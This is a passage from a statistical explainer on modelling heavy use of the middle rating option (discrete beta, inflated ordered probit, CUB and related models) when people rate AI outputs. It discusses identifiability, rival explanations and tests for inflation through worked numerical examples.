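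Before adding a spike, Taverne and Lambert advise plotting the answers separately for different kinds of respondent and considering whether people might choose the crowded point systematically. The analyst can then compare the fit with and without the spike. This is sensible advice, but a better fit with the spike shows only that the beta curve alone did not account for some of the answers at that point. The curve alone would also fit badly if raters counted a wider range as "average" than the equal slices allow.

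### Belgians in the political centre

Taverne and Lambert's one application to real data used the 2012 European Social Survey, which asked people to place themselves from 0 (left) to 10 (right). They analysed the 1,426 Belgians with no missing answers. About 35% chose 5, far more than chose any other point. They suggest that some of these people always choose the middle because they don't care about politics or don't think in terms of left and right, while others lean toward the centre and could have answered 4 or 6.

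Three predictors of the spike remained in their final model:

| Predictor | Coefficient | Effect on the odds of a systematic 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.478 | multiplied by 1.61 |
| Each further level of education | −0.164 | divided by 1.18 |
| Each step up in perceived social position, from 0 to 10 | −0.155 | divided by 1.17 |

The intercept is 0.087, so the coefficients can be turned into a probability. For a man at education level 3 who places himself at 5 in society,

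0.087 − 3 × 0.164 − 5 × 0.155 = −1.18

which gives π = 0.24. For a woman with the same answers, the sum is −0.70 and π is 0.33. The range of uncertainty is wide: the 95% interval for the coefficient of being female runs from 0.12 to 0.82, so the odds could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.3 times as high.

In the fitted model, women who gave graded answers were also slightly further left than men. A plain average would mix these two differences, since systematic 5s bring the women's average closer to the centre. Separating such differences is also the main reason to use the model for ratings of AI outputs. If longer answers receive more 3s, an analyst would want to know whether raters have a lower opinion of them or more often choose 3 by default.

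The example gives little reason to trust the separation, though. Taverne and Lambert did not compare the estimated spike with any outside evidence, such as the reasons people gave for choosing 5. The link with education would appear if some people chose 5 out of indifference, but also if less educated people more often held firm centrist views. Such views are plausible in Belgium, where several parties place themselves in the centre. Taverne and Lambert also used the same data to choose the predictors and estimate their effects, dropping the weaker predictors step by step. This tends to make the remaining effects look stronger and more certain than they are.

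### Crowded ends without end spikes

Crowding at either end of the scale has a simpler explanation than crowding in the middle, because opinions can be more extreme than the scale can record. For example, a rater who thinks one summary is excellent and another even better has to give both a 5. So when ratings of good systems crowd at the top, as they often do, an analyst may not need to add a spike there.

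*Bayesian Discretised Beta Regression for Analysis of Ratings Data*, by Sharabiani, Mahani and colleagues, builds on this idea in DBR, a package for the statistical language R. The paper first presents a discrete beta model with a spike at each end, but DBR stretches the end slices instead. On a scale from 1 to 5, the hidden opinion normally runs from 0.5 to 5.5, and each score covers one unit. DBR estimates from the data how far the range should extend at either end. If it extends to 0 and 6, the scores 1 and 5 each cover one and a half units, and Beta(2, 2) opinions give shares of 15.6%, 22.0%, 24.8%, 22.0% and 15.6%. The ends gain about 5 percentage points each without the model assuming a second kind of rater.

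Sharabiani and colleagues' example uses 1,318 observations from a survey of nearly 10,000 patients at UK clinics, who rated from 0 to 10 how much pain interfered with their lives. The scores clustered at both ends of the scale. After stretching the end slices, the researchers drew simulated scores from the fitted model, and a standard statistical test found no difference between the distributions of the simulated and real scores.

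Kubinec offers a similar solution for continuous scales, such as a slider from 0 to 100 rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In ordered beta regression, the predictors add up to a single number η, and two cut points, k₁ and k₂, decide how likely an end score is:

P(0) = 1 − g(η − k₁)

P(between 0 and 1) = g(η − k₁) − g(η − k₂)

P(1) = g(η − k₂)

Here g is the inverse of the logit. Scores between 0 and 1 follow a beta curve whose mean also depends on η. With cut points at −2 and 2, 12% of scores fall at each end when η is 0. Raising η to 1 lowers the share of 0s to 5% and raises the share of 1s to 27%. A predictor that raises the share of 1s therefore always lowers the share of 0s.

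The zero-and-one-inflated model has no such rule. Kubinec fitted both models to historical data on how far European countries had extended the vote, scored from 0 to 100. The zero-and-one-inflated model estimated that rising national income made both zero suffrage and full suffrage more likely. Ordered beta regression estimated that rising income made zero suffrage less likely and the higher scores more likely, which is easier to understand if the scores measure one thing. In his simulations, the other models got the direction of an effect wrong three to four times as often as ordered beta regression. However, he generated the data from ordered beta regression, so the simulations favored it in the same way that Taverne and Lambert's tests favored their model.

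Kosmidis and Zeileis propose extended-support beta regression, which lets the hidden opinion extend past both ends of the scale. The beta curve runs from −u to 1 + u, and the model records anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. If u is 0.1 and the curve is flat, 0.1 of its total width of 1.2 lies beyond each end of the scale, so 8.3% of scores land exactly on each end. To keep u from growing without good reason, Kosmidis and Zeileis average over many possible values and favour small ones. The method suits tests with a ceiling. In one of their examples, 13 of 44 children got a perfect reading score, presumably because the test was too easy to measure how well they could read.

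They prefer this to end spikes partly because it needs fewer parameters. They analysed an experiment in which 570 participants, each a school student or a pair of students, decided how many tokens to bet on a lottery. Their model had 12 parameters, and the versions with a spike at each end had 19 or 25. Only 1.5% of participants never bet anything and 5.3% always bet everything. These were too few to estimate so many effects, and some spike coefficients came out infinite. An analyst who gives a spike many predictors but has few default answers can expect similar trouble.

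Kubinec still sees a use for end spikes when an end score represents a different kind of case. For example, a country where nobody can vote might be a dictatorship, not just a country with very limited suffrage. For AI outputs, a spike might make sense at 1 if raters automatically give that score to any refusal, but probably not at 5 if they give it to excellent summaries.

None of this solves the problem of the middle, because an opinion can lie beyond a 5 but not beyond a 3. The closest equivalent to a stretched end would be a wider middle slice, which treats every 3 as a graded opinion. Ordered probit can widen the slice, and statisticians have also added a middle spike to the model.

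### A gap in the software

Sharabiani and colleagues knew of no open-source software for Taverne and Lambert's model, which Taverne and Lambert had fitted with their own Fortran code. Sharabiani and colleagues' own software, DBR, fits a similar model, but it has no midpoint spike, and its predictors affect only the mean. They left the spike out because the extra parameters would increase the risk of overfitting, where the model adapts to chance features of the sample. They add that a neutral option may give people an easy way to avoid taking a side, and they list a midpoint spike as future work.

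Overfitting is a reasonable concern when the spike has many predictors and the study is small. A constant π adds only one parameter, so it adds little risk of overfitting with thousands of ratings. The greater danger is that opinions do not follow the assumed curve, which would make the estimate precise but wrong.

*A Beta Way*, a recent tutorial for psychologists by Geller, Kubinec and colleagues, also leaves out spikes at the midpoint. It covers three ways to handle responses at the ends of the scale: beta regression with a spike at 0, beta regression with spikes at 0 and 1, and ordered beta regression.

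AI researchers have used beta regression on ratings, but without a midpoint spike. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people rated paragraphs that others had written with or without AI help. They rated 20 of the 29 attributes on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers fitted beta regressions to these ratings after moving all the scores strictly between 0 and 1. This removes exact 0s and 1s, which the model can't handle, but it can also affect the results. When Kosmidis and Zeileis reanalysed the 44 reading scores, the evidence that dyslexia changed the effect of IQ ranged from weak to strong depending on how far they moved the scores. The risk is smaller if few people choose the exact ends.

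*Introducing the Choice-Confidence (CHOCO) Model for Bimodal Data from Subjective Ratings* applied a mixture of two beta curves to judgements of whether faces were real or AI-generated. One curve covers the "real" half of the scale and the other covers the "AI-generated" half, with distance from the centre representing confidence. In two datasets, with 141 and 189 participants, people were more likely to judge attractive faces to be real. A middle answer on this kind of scale means that the person can't tell, which is different from judging something to be of middling quality.

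The software for that model has an optional third curve for answers clustered around the centre. But SubjectiveScalesModels.jl's *Choice-Confidence (Choco) Model*, a documentation page, warns that estimating the size of this cluster "requires a lot of data" and currently fails. Its worked example simulates 10,000 answers with 15% in the central cluster, then fits a model that leaves the cluster out. This failure may not carry over to a spike on a five-point scale, because the software models a continuous slider and a central cluster that has width. Still, anyone who writes their own code for Taverne and Lambert's model should first check that it can recover a known π from simulated ratings.

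## When the data can tell a default answer from a moderate opinion

Software will print an estimate of π whether or not the ratings contain any information about it. The analyst therefore has to check whether π is identified, meaning that only one value of π would fit unlimited ratings.

### Counting the unknowns

A single five-point histogram contains four free proportions, because the fifth share follows from the other four. Without predictors, subtracting two unknowns for the beta curve and one for each spike leaves:

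| Scale | Free proportions | Left over with one spike | With two spikes | With three spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 points | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 points | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

A five-point scale gives four independent proportions. A model with one spike uses three of them, which leaves one for checking the fit. A model with spikes at 1 and 5 uses all four, so a good fit is no evidence for it. A model with spikes at 1, 3 and 5 needs five, so many different combinations of default rates fit equally well. Simone notes that the standard goodness-of-fit test needs at least one spare proportion.

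A model can pass this count and still have unknowns that the data can't determine, as *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) warns for mixtures of categorical variables. For Taverne and Lambert's model, though, the count is enough, because Ursino and Gasparini's argument about crossing curves also applies to it. Suppose two versions of the model, with different values of π, gave the same share at every score. Each version multiplies its beta curve by its own 1 − π, and the two scaled curves would need equal areas in every slice without a spike, so they would have to cross inside each of those slices. But scaled beta curves, like unscaled ones, cross at most twice, so this is impossible with three or more scale points without a spike, and a five-point scale with a spike at 3 has four.

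Similarly, Iannario (2010) proved in *On the identifiability of a mixture model for ordinal data* that a mixture of a binomial and a uniform distribution, which has two unknowns, is identifiable on scales with more than three categories.

These proofs assume that the model has the right shape for graded opinion. Phung, Lee and colleagues (2024) dropped this kind of assumption in *Zero Inflation as a Missing Data Problem*. One of their examples is hospital records that list a complication as absent when nobody had enough information to tell. They proved that the data alone can't determine the distribution of the true values, even if whether a value is missing is unrelated to the value itself.

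The same is true of 3s. In the invented histogram (7.8%, 18.6%, 47.2%, 18.6% and 7.8%), π could be anything from 0 to 47.2% if the distribution of honest opinions can have any shape. At the top of that range, honest raters would never give a 3, although 35% of them would give a 2 and another 35% a 4. Hardly anyone would believe that, because we don't expect opinions to be distributed this way, but the histogram is consistent with it.

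### Rivals that fit as well as the spike

More believable shapes also disagree about π:

| Explanation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Default answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2), equal slices, spike at 3 | 7.8% | 18.6% | 47.2% | 18.6% | 7.8% | 25% |
| Normal curve, equal bands, spike at 3 | 7.8% | 18.6% | 47.2% | 18.6% | 7.8% | 21% |
| Ordered probit, unequal bands | 7.8% | 18.6% | 47.2% | 18.6% | 7.8% | 0 |
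| Beta(5, 5), equal slices | 2.0% | 24.7% | 46.7% | 24.7% | 2.0% | 0 |
| 61% middling outputs, 39% of every quality | 7.9% | 18.4% | 47.5% | 18.4% | 7.9% | 0 |

The normal curve in the second row has cut points at ±0.43 and ±1.29, so its three inner bands are equally wide. Using it instead of the beta curve changes the estimate from 25% to 21%. Both models fit perfectly, so we can't use the spare proportion to choose between them.

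An ordered probit with cut points near ±0.63 and ±1.42 fits the ratings without any default answers. Brown, Harris and Spencer (2020) point out in *Modelling category inflation with multiple inflation processes* that an ordinary ordered probit can "inflate" any crowded category by moving its cut points. Adding a spike for default answers gives the model five unknowns, the four cut points and the default share π, and every π from 0 to 47.2% then fits the ratings exactly.

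Even without a spike, if the cut points are free, different average opinions can produce the same answers. *Clustering Longitudinal Ordinal Data via Finite Mixture of Matrix-Variate Distributions* (2024) gives an example with two response options, in which opinions that average 1.5 with a cut point at 1.5 produce the same answers as opinions that average 0 with a cut point at 0. Taverne and Lambert's equal slices, which fix the cut points, avoid this problem.

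Beta(5, 5) is roughly what you would expect from raters who judge everything but avoid extreme scores. Out of 30 ratings, it predicts about one at the ends of the scale, compared with five for the spiked model. You could easily reject it with a large sample, but 30 ratings might not be enough to distinguish the two models.

Ratings at the ends of the scale can also come from other sources. In the last row of the table, opinions about the middling outputs follow the narrow curve Beta(11, 11), and the other outputs receive each score equally often. The result differs from the histogram by at most four ratings in 1,000 at any score, and a slightly wider curve would match it more closely. The same row could also mean that 39% of the ratings are random clicks and the rest are careful judgements of middling outputs. Neither interpretation includes any default 3s, but an analyst who fitted the spiked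 beta model would report that a quarter of the ratings were defaults.

The problem also arises with real data. Simone analysed German voters' ratings of how likely they were ever to vote for each party, on a scale that she reduced from ten points to nine. Her models had separate curves for firm opponents and firm supporters, plus either a spike or a smooth hump in the middle. As the hump narrows, it turns into the spike. She compared the models by BIC, which falls as fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better.

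For the Social Democrats in 2002, with 2,738 respondents, the spike model scored 11,880.6 and the hump model 11,882.6. In 2008 the hump model scored better by about nine points, and Simone concluded that neutrality had turned into broader indecision. The 2008 result is fairly clear, but the change is less certain because the two models scored almost the same in 2002.

The analyst also can't safely keep adding beta curves to cover every kind of output. Simone shows that any beta curve is exactly equal to a mixture of two others. Beta(2, 2), for example, is half Beta(2, 3) and half Beta(3, 2), so no number of ratings could show whether there was one group of opinions or two equal groups, one slightly more critical than the other.

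With only one histogram, the estimate of π depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A longer scale helps somewhat, because the extra proportions can reveal that the curve is badly wrong, but ratings of outputs that honest raters would seldom score 3 help more.

### Good outputs make the defaults visible

Suppose the same raters also score a batch of good outputs, for which graded opinion follows Beta(8, 2). The table compares two habits. In the first, a quarter of the ratings are default 3s. In the second, raters soften their scores as in the first section, moving a quarter of the 1s and 5s one step toward the middle and changing about 35% of the 2s and 4s to 3s.

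| Good outputs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest opinions | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.7% | 36.6% | 56.4% |
| With 25% default 3s | 0.0% | 0.3% | 30.0% | 27.4% | 42.3% |
| With softened scores | 0.0% | 0.2% | 19.8% | 37.7% | 42.3% |

The two habits gave identical histograms for average outputs, but they give different ones here. Default answers produce a second peak at 3, visible without fitting a model, while softening turns many 5s into 4s and leaves a single slope. Of the 3s in the default row, 83% (0.25/0.30) are defaults, compared with 53% for the average outputs.

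The estimate also depends less on the exact shape of the curve. If s is the share of honest raters who give a 3, rearranging the formula for the spike gives

π = (share of 3s − s) / (1 − s)

Suppose the true s is 1.5 times the value the beta curve implies. For the good outputs, s rises from 6.7% to 10%, and π falls from 25% to 22%. For the average outputs, s rises from 29.6% to 44.4%, and π falls from 25% to 5%.

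Two batches also provide eight free proportions instead of four. An ordered probit with a spike has seven unknowns: four cut points, the average and spread of opinion in the second batch relative to the first, and one default rate, π. Because there are now fewer unknowns than free proportions, it may be possible to estimate π even without assuming equal slices.

This works only if every answer in the good batch is good. A system that writes one mediocre answer for every three excellent ones would produce the same two peaks, even if every 3 was an accurate rating. The analyst therefore needs evidence of quality besides these ratings, for example from including items of known quality. Raters may also default less often when an answer is obviously good, in which case the π estimated from the good batch would be too low for an average batch.

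### Predictors that affect only the spike

Another approach is to look for something that changes how often raters default but doesn't change their opinions. When economists leave a predictor out of one part of a model for this kind of reason, they call it an exclusion restriction. For example, if a study shows outputs in random order, those in the second half of a session are on average no better or worse than those in the first, but tired raters may give more default 3s.

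Suppose the default rate rises from 10% to 25% during the session, and honest opinions follow Beta(2, 2) throughout:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 9.4% | 22.3% | 36.6% | 22.3% | 9.4% |
| Second half | 7.8% | 18.6% | 47.2% | 18.6% | 7.8% |

Every score except 3 becomes a sixth less common in the second half. That gives the ratio of the two values of 1 − π without any assumption about the curve, but not either default rate. If nobody defaulted in the first half, the rate in the second half would be 16.7%. If 10% did, it would be 25%. To estimate the default rates themselves, the analyst still needs a curve or some other reason to believe a particular starting rate. The comparison also fails if tired raters become harsher or start avoiding the ends of the scale.

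Putting every predictor in both parts of the model may make the parts hard to tell apart. Tomo, Eguchi and Yoneoka (2026), in *Zero-Inflated Logistic Regression Models with Shared Design*, studied this problem in a simpler model with a yes-or-no outcome. A "yes" requires two things to happen, so its probability is the product of two probabilities, each with its own regression equation. Swapping the equations leaves the product unchanged. When both equations use the same predictors, the data can therefore determine the two equations, under fairly mild conditions, but not which is which. An earlier proof that avoided this ambiguity required a continuous predictor that appeared in only one equation.

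An analyst who recorded only whether each rating was a 3 would have this problem. A default rate of 25% with 29.6% honest 3s gives the same total as a default rate of 29.6% with 25% honest 3s. The full discrete beta model separates the two cases because the 1s, 2s, 4s and 5s provide separate information about the curve, which is a good reason not to collapse the scale before fitting the model.

Leaving a predictor out is risky too. Tomo and colleagues also proved that ignoring the inflation can reverse the sign of an effect if the predictor has strong, opposite effects in the two parts of the model. For example, longer answers might be better but lead more raters to skip reading them. An analyst who assumed that length affected only opinion could then wrongly conclude that raters disliked long answers.

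Simulations suggest that a model with a middle spike can work without an exclusion restriction if its other assumptions hold. Bagozzi and Mukherjee (2012), in *A Mixture Model for Middle-category Inflation in Ordered Survey Responses*, tested an ordered probit with a spike on datasets of 2,000 answers, in which 60% of the middle category was inflated. They removed the one predictor that appeared only in the spike's equation. The estimates hardly changed, except that some became much more biased in a version of the model that lets unmeasured influences on the spike and on opinion be correlated.

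They recommend at least 2,000 observations if inflation is moderate or higher. But they generated the opinions from the same normal curve that the model assumed, so their tests don't show how much an exclusion restriction helps when opinions don't follow that curve.

A measurement taken alongside each rating can do more than a predictor of this kind. Phung and colleagues show that it can replace the assumption about shape if it is a proxy, meaning that it is related to whether an answer is a default but otherwise unrelated to the true opinion. The analyst also has to know how strongly the proxy and the defaults are related.

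Suppose the proxy is a very fast answer. In the invented data, 10% of the 1s, 2s, 4s and 5s are fast, and so are 36.5% of the 3s. If the model is right that defaults occur only at 3, then 10% is the fast share among honest ratings. If the analyst also knows that 60% of defaults are fast, the share of 3s that are defaults is

(36.5 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 53%

and π is 0.53 × 0.472, or 25%, without any beta curve.

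The 60% is usually a guess, but the data still limit π. If every default is fast, π is 14%, and if only 36.5% of them are, it is 47%. The data rule out a guess of 30%, because it would make 132% of the 3s defaults. The range of 14% to 47% is wide but excludes zero. It also depends on honest raters taking equally long over every kind of output, which isn't certain, since a middling output might be slower to judge than an obviously bad one.

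Repeated ratings are another source of information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) considers language models that give several yes-or-no verdicts on the same item. It shows that separating two hidden classes of item requires at least three verdicts per item, assuming the verdicts are independent within each class.

The same reasoning applies to raters who differ in how often they give a 3. Suppose a quarter of raters always click 3 and the others do so 29.6% of the time. Then 27% of raters will give 3s to three similar outputs in a row. If every rater instead defaults on a random quarter of the outputs, only 11% will. The figure is the same if nobody defaults and 47.2% of honest opinions are 3s. Repeated ratings can therefore help identify habitual defaulters, but they can't distinguish random defaults spread evenly across raters from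 moderate opinions.

### Testing for a spike

A tall bar at 3 is a poor test for default answers. Brown and colleagues argue that unequal cut points can also produce one, and that default answers don't always do so. If the good outputs from the earlier example had a default rate of only 5%, the shares from 1 to 5 would be 0.0%, 0.4%, 11.3%, 34.7% and 53.6%, with no second peak, although 44% of the 3s would be defaults. Brown and colleagues therefore want analysts to decide whether to use such a model based on a hypothesis about the second process. For AI outputs, the analyst should be able to say why these raters would choose 3 without judging, and which predictors should affect that choice.

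When the default rate π is small, its regression coefficients are hard to estimate. Suppose π for average outputs is 1% for short answers and 2% for long ones, so the odds roughly double. With 1,000 ratings of each kind, the short answers would get roughly 300 3s, and the long ones would get about seven more because of the higher default rate. Chance alone typically moves each count by about 14, so the study would probably miss the effect.

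As π gets closer to zero, the estimate of its logit can diverge toward minus infinity. Reducing π from 0.1% to 0.01% changes the expected number of 3s in 1,000 ratings by less than one, but moves the logit from −6.9 to −9.2. Brown and colleagues list the usual symptoms: estimated probabilities close to zero, huge standard errors, and software that fails to converge. In one of their experiments, a more elaborate inflated model, which included a process missing from the simulated data, failed to converge in nearly half the runs.

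Many researchers have used the Vuong test to decide whether a model needs inflation. The test compares how well two models fit and treats the result as a draw from a normal distribution if they fit equally well. R Documentation's *Vuong's non-nested hypothesis test*, the help page for one implementation, gives a zero-inflated count model and an ordinary one as an example of a suitable pair.

Wilson (2015), in *The misuse of the Vuong test for non-nested models*, points out that this version of the test is for models that don't contain each other, but an inflated model contains the ordinary model as the case π = 0. When there is no inflation, many samples happen to contain slightly fewer zeros than expected. A negative π would fit them best, but π can't go below zero, so the estimate stops there. Wilson simulated 100,000 datasets without inflation, and the test statistic never fell below −0.00082,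 whereas a normal statistic centred on zero would be negative half the time. Modelling π through a logit doesn't solve the problem, because it only moves π = 0 to minus infinity.

In *Testing for zero inflation in count models*, Desmarais and Harden (2013) proposed a correction for the inflated model's extra parameters. Wilson replies that such corrections shift the distribution of the test statistic but don't make it normal. He adds that the test addresses the wrong question, because a non-significant result means only that neither model fits better and doesn't rule out inflation.

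These papers concern counts, but the same boundary exists for a spike at 3. A likelihood ratio test can allow for it. The statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. Wilson's early results suggest that, when π has no predictors, this statistic is often exactly zero and otherwise follows a chi-square distribution. An analyst can also find the test's threshold by simulating ratings from the fitted model without a spike, then fitting both models to each simulated dataset. Another option is to allow negative values of π, meaning fewer 3s than the curve predicts, so that zero is no longer at the edge of π's range.

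For the invented 1,000 ratings, the best-fitting beta curve without a spike is close to Beta(2.9, 2.9). It predicts about 358 threes, but the data contain 472. The likelihood ratio statistic for adding a spike is about 87, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. For the ordered probit, the same statistic is zero because that model already fits perfectly without a spike. The test therefore gives overwhelming evidence that a beta curve with equal slices can't explain the ratings on its own, but no evidence that anyone gave a default answer.

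Taverne and Lambert suggest comparing the models with a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than the other, averaging over each model's prior. This avoids the boundary problem, but the result depends on the prior. As noted earlier, their uniform prior favours extreme default rates. In a model without predictors, it puts 27% of its probability on rates above 99%. Those rates fit almost any real ratings very poorly, so including them in the average lowers the Bayes factor for the model with a spike. The comparison could therefore favour the model without a spike even when a weak spike exists.

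Even a valid test for inflation can distort the analysis if its result decides which model to report. *The consequences of checking for zero-inflation and overdispersion* (2019) calls this a "catch-22" because ignoring inflation can lead to invalid conclusions, but so can choosing a model based on a test with too little data to detect it. The bias matters less in large samples. In a small rating study, an analyst who reports π only when the test is significant will tend to report estimates that are too high by chance.

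## Other models of the same middle answers

Political scientists, statisticians and test designers have built other models of heavy use of the middle option. These models are based on different assumptions about what a middle answer is, so they would give different default rates. For the invented 1,000 ratings, 47.2% of which are 3s, their estimates of the share given without judgement range from 0 to 42%.

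### People with no opinion to report

In *A Mixture Model for Middle-category Inflation in Ordered Survey Responses*, Bagozzi and Mukherjee start from evidence that uninformed people often answer "neither agree nor disagree" to save face, even when the survey offers "don't know". Their middle-inflated ordered probit has two equations. One gives the probability h that a person has an opinion, and the other sorts opinions into scores:

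h = Φ(γ₀ + γ₁w₁ + …)

P(Y = 3) = (1 − h) + h × [Φ(c₃ − η) − Φ(c₂ − η)]

P(Y = k) = h × [Φ(cₖ − η) − Φ(cₖ₋₁ − η)] for every other score k

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the w's are predictors of having an opinion, η is the sum of the effects on the opinion itself, and the c's are cut points. The default rate is 1 − h. The model has the same structure as Taverne and Lambert's, but uses a normal curve and free cut points instead of a beta curve and equal slices. The signs are also reversed, so a positive γ here means fewer default answers.

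The version with correlated influences on the two equations could matter for ratings of AI outputs if raters who read carefully enough to form a view also rate more harshly.

Bagozzi and Mukherjee tested the models on simulated answers with three options, starting at 30% inflation in the middle one. They generated 1,000 datasets at each of three sizes (2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 answers). The 95% intervals from an ordinary ordered probit almost never contained the true intercept or the true upper cut point. The inflated models' intervals contained them 78–90% of the time, still short of 95% even though the models were correct. The ordinary model estimated the effect of a predictor on opinion slightly more accurately than the inflated ones with 2,000 answers, but not in the larger datasets. Raising inflation to 60% and 90% improved the inflated models' results and worsened the ordinary model's.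 These tests provide little evidence about a rating study in which 5% of answers are defaults.

Their main application used a 2002 Eurobarometer survey of people in countries that were applying to join the European Union. Of 9,113 respondents, 10.8% called membership a bad thing, 33.1% neither good nor bad, and 56.1% a good thing. People who knew more about the EU and their country's application were less likely to give a default answer. An ordinary ordered probit suggested that women were less favourable to membership than men. When the model separated whether people had an opinion from what that opinion was, the direct relationship between being a woman and favouring membership appeared to be positive. Women's answers had looked less favourable because more of them were defaults.

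An analyst would want this kind of correction for AI outputs that raters tend to skip. But according to Brown and colleagues, Bagozzi and Mukherjee had counted "don't know" answers in this survey as "neither good nor bad", so some of the inflation came from the coding and not from people saving face.

They did the same in a study of support for the anti-nuclear movement in four Western European countries, where the combined middle category held 52% of answers. Better-educated people were less supportive in the ordinary model, but education had no significant effect in the inflated model. They judged the inflated model by its fit, including the Vuong test that Wilson later criticised, and by whether its coefficients had the expected signs. Since the survey had recorded who said "don't know", a more direct test would be to check whether the model gave those people a higher probability of answering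 by default than people with mild opinions.

### A pull that depends on the opinion

In Bagozzi and Mukherjee's model, a defaulter has no opinion. Brown and colleagues assume instead that everyone leans toward some answer and that some people are pushed from it to the middle. The strength of the push can depend on where they lean. If oₖ is the share of people who lean toward score k, and dₖ is the chance that such a person ends up at 3, then without correlated influences

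P(Y = k) = oₖ × (1 − dₖ) for every k except 3

P(Y = 3) = o₃ + o₁d₁ + o₂d₂ + o₄d₄ + o₅d₅

If all four d's are equal, this model reduces to the earlier one, with d as the default rate. Unequal d's could describe raters who dislike giving harsh scores and so change a 1 to a 3 more often than they change a 5 to a 3.

Brown and colleagues refitted the Eurobarometer data and asked how much of the middle category would disappear without the push:

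| Model | Middle answers attributed to inflation |
|---|---|
| Middle-inflated ordered probit | 33% |
| The same, with correlated influences | 43% |
| Generalised model | 53% |
| Generalised model, with correlated influences | 54% |

These percentages leave out defaulters who would have chosen the middle anyway, so they differ from both the default rate and the probability that a middle answer is a default. In the first model, removing inflation lowers the middle share from 33.1% to 22.2%, a drop of 10.9 points, or 33% of the middle answers. The default rate is about 14%, since 14% plus 22.2% of the remaining 86% comes to 33.1%. So about 42% of the middle answers are defaults. For the invented ratings with Beta(2, 2) opinions, 37% of the 3s are attributed to inflation, 53% of the 3s are defaults, and the default rate is 25%. A study that reports "the share of middle answers due to defaulting"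 needs to specify which figure it is reporting.

The models also give different estimates of people's underlying opinions. The plain model estimates that 12.8% of people would call membership a bad thing if there were no inflation, compared with 18.9% in the generalised model. The generalised estimates imply that roughly 43% of people who leaned toward "bad" chose the middle answer instead, compared with 14% of those who leaned toward "good".

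A specification test favoured the generalised model over the plain one (p = 0.001). When both models allowed correlated influences, the evidence was weaker, at p = 0.086 on one test and 0.016 on another. Rejecting the plain model also doesn't show that the generalised model is right, or even that anyone chose the middle answer by default. When Brown and colleagues simulated answers from an ordinary ordered probit, with no inflation, the same test rejected the plain inflated model in favour of the generalised one 48% of the time. They count this in the test's favour, since it shows that the test can detect a wrong model.

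Predictive accuracy doesn't settle how many middle answers are due to inflation either. Brown and colleagues tested three models on 925 respondents held out of the fitting. The ordinary ordered probit, which attributes none of the middle answers to inflation, and the plain inflated model, which attributes a third, each predicted 546 answers correctly. The generalised model, which attributes half, predicted 552.

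The generalised model has far too many unknowns to estimate from a single five-point histogram. Suppose opinions in the invented batch are spread evenly, with 20% at each score. Moving 61% of the 1s and 5s and 7% of the 2s and 4s to the middle, which is 27% of all ratings, reproduces the histogram exactly. Other opinion distributions would give different percentages. The model is useful only with predictors, or with batches of different quality.

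### Random answers and a refuge option

CUB models, which statisticians in Naples developed, start from the idea that an answer mixes feeling with uncertainty. The name stands for a combination of a uniform and a binomial distribution. On a five-point scale,

P(Y = k) = ω × B(k) + (1 − ω) / 5

B(k) is the binomial part, which builds the score from four yes-or-no trials, as in beta-binomial regression. The chance of success, f, measures how favourable the feeling is:

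B(k) = C(4, k − 1) × f^(k − 1) × (1 − f)^(5 − k)

C(4, k − 1) counts the ways to get k − 1 successes in four trials. The weight 1 − ω is the share of answers that fall evenly on all five options. (CUB papers call the weight ω "π", so a high π in them means less uncertainty, the opposite of a high default rate.)

Iannario (2012), in *Modelling shelter choices in a class of mixture models for ordinal responses*, adds a refuge for people who pick one particular option just to simplify a demanding choice. If that option is 3 and δ is the share of people who take refuge there,

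P(Y = 3) = δ + (1 − δ) × [ω × B(3) + (1 − ω) / 5]

and the other scores are 1 − δ times the original formula.

The refuge need not be the midpoint. In *Fitting mixture models for feeling and uncertainty for rating data analysis*, Cerulli, Simone and colleagues (2022) fitted the models to 2,179 students' ratings, from 1 to 7, of their satisfaction with the opening hours of a university advice service in Naples. The basic model predicted that 21% would choose 5, but 25% did. Adding a refuge at 5 clearly improved the fit and gave a δ of about 10%. But the observed shares of 5, 6 and 7 were almost flat, at 25%, 23% and 28%, whereas the basic model predicted a peak at 6. Some students may have used 5 as a refuge, or the binomial curve may have been too narrow for the students' real opinions.

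The two kinds of careless answer have very different effects on the invented histogram. Without a refuge, CUB can't reproduce it. As noted earlier, four trials can put at most 37.5% of ratings at 3, and random answers only lower that share. The best fit has 6% random answers and predicts 364 threes instead of 472. With a refuge at 3, the fit is perfect:

| Source of the rating | Share of all ratings | Share of all ratings that are 3s |
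|---|---|---|
| Feeling | 57.6% | 21.6% |
| Random answers | 21.0% | 4.2% |
| Refuge at 3 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Total | 100% | 47.2% |

An analyst could report a default rate of 21%, counting only the refuge, or 42%, counting every answer that did not come from feeling. An inflated discrete beta regression would give 25% for the same ratings. It has no separate term for random clicks, so it counts the 1s and 5s they produce as opinions and fits a wider curve.

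The random part can represent something other than carelessness. Cerulli and colleagues accept that it could represent a group of people who choose at random, but when the model has no predictors, they treat it as a summary of how varied the answers are. A medical example in *Mixture Models for Ordinal Responses to Account for Uncertainty of Choice*, by Tutz, Schneider and colleagues (2014), supports this caution. Tutz and colleagues replaced the binomial part with an ordered logit, which can take more shapes, and applied the model to 219 arthritis patients in a trial of a new drug. The model estimated that 29.4% of the assessments, which ranged from "much improvement" to "much worse", were random.

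Random answers at that rate would put 5.9% of patients in each of the five categories, and 13 of the 219 patients, also 5.9%, were "much worse". The model therefore treated essentially every "much worse" as a random answer, which is hard to believe of a clinical assessment. It also estimated that the drug multiplied the odds of a better outcome by 1.48, compared with 1.34 when random answers were left out of the model. Tutz and colleagues show in general that leaving out real random answers makes effects look too small. By the same logic, including random answers that never happened will make effects look too large.

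If the ordered logit's cut points are free, the share of random answers in the invented histogram can be anything from 0 to 39%. A higher share would produce more 1s and 5s than the histogram contains.

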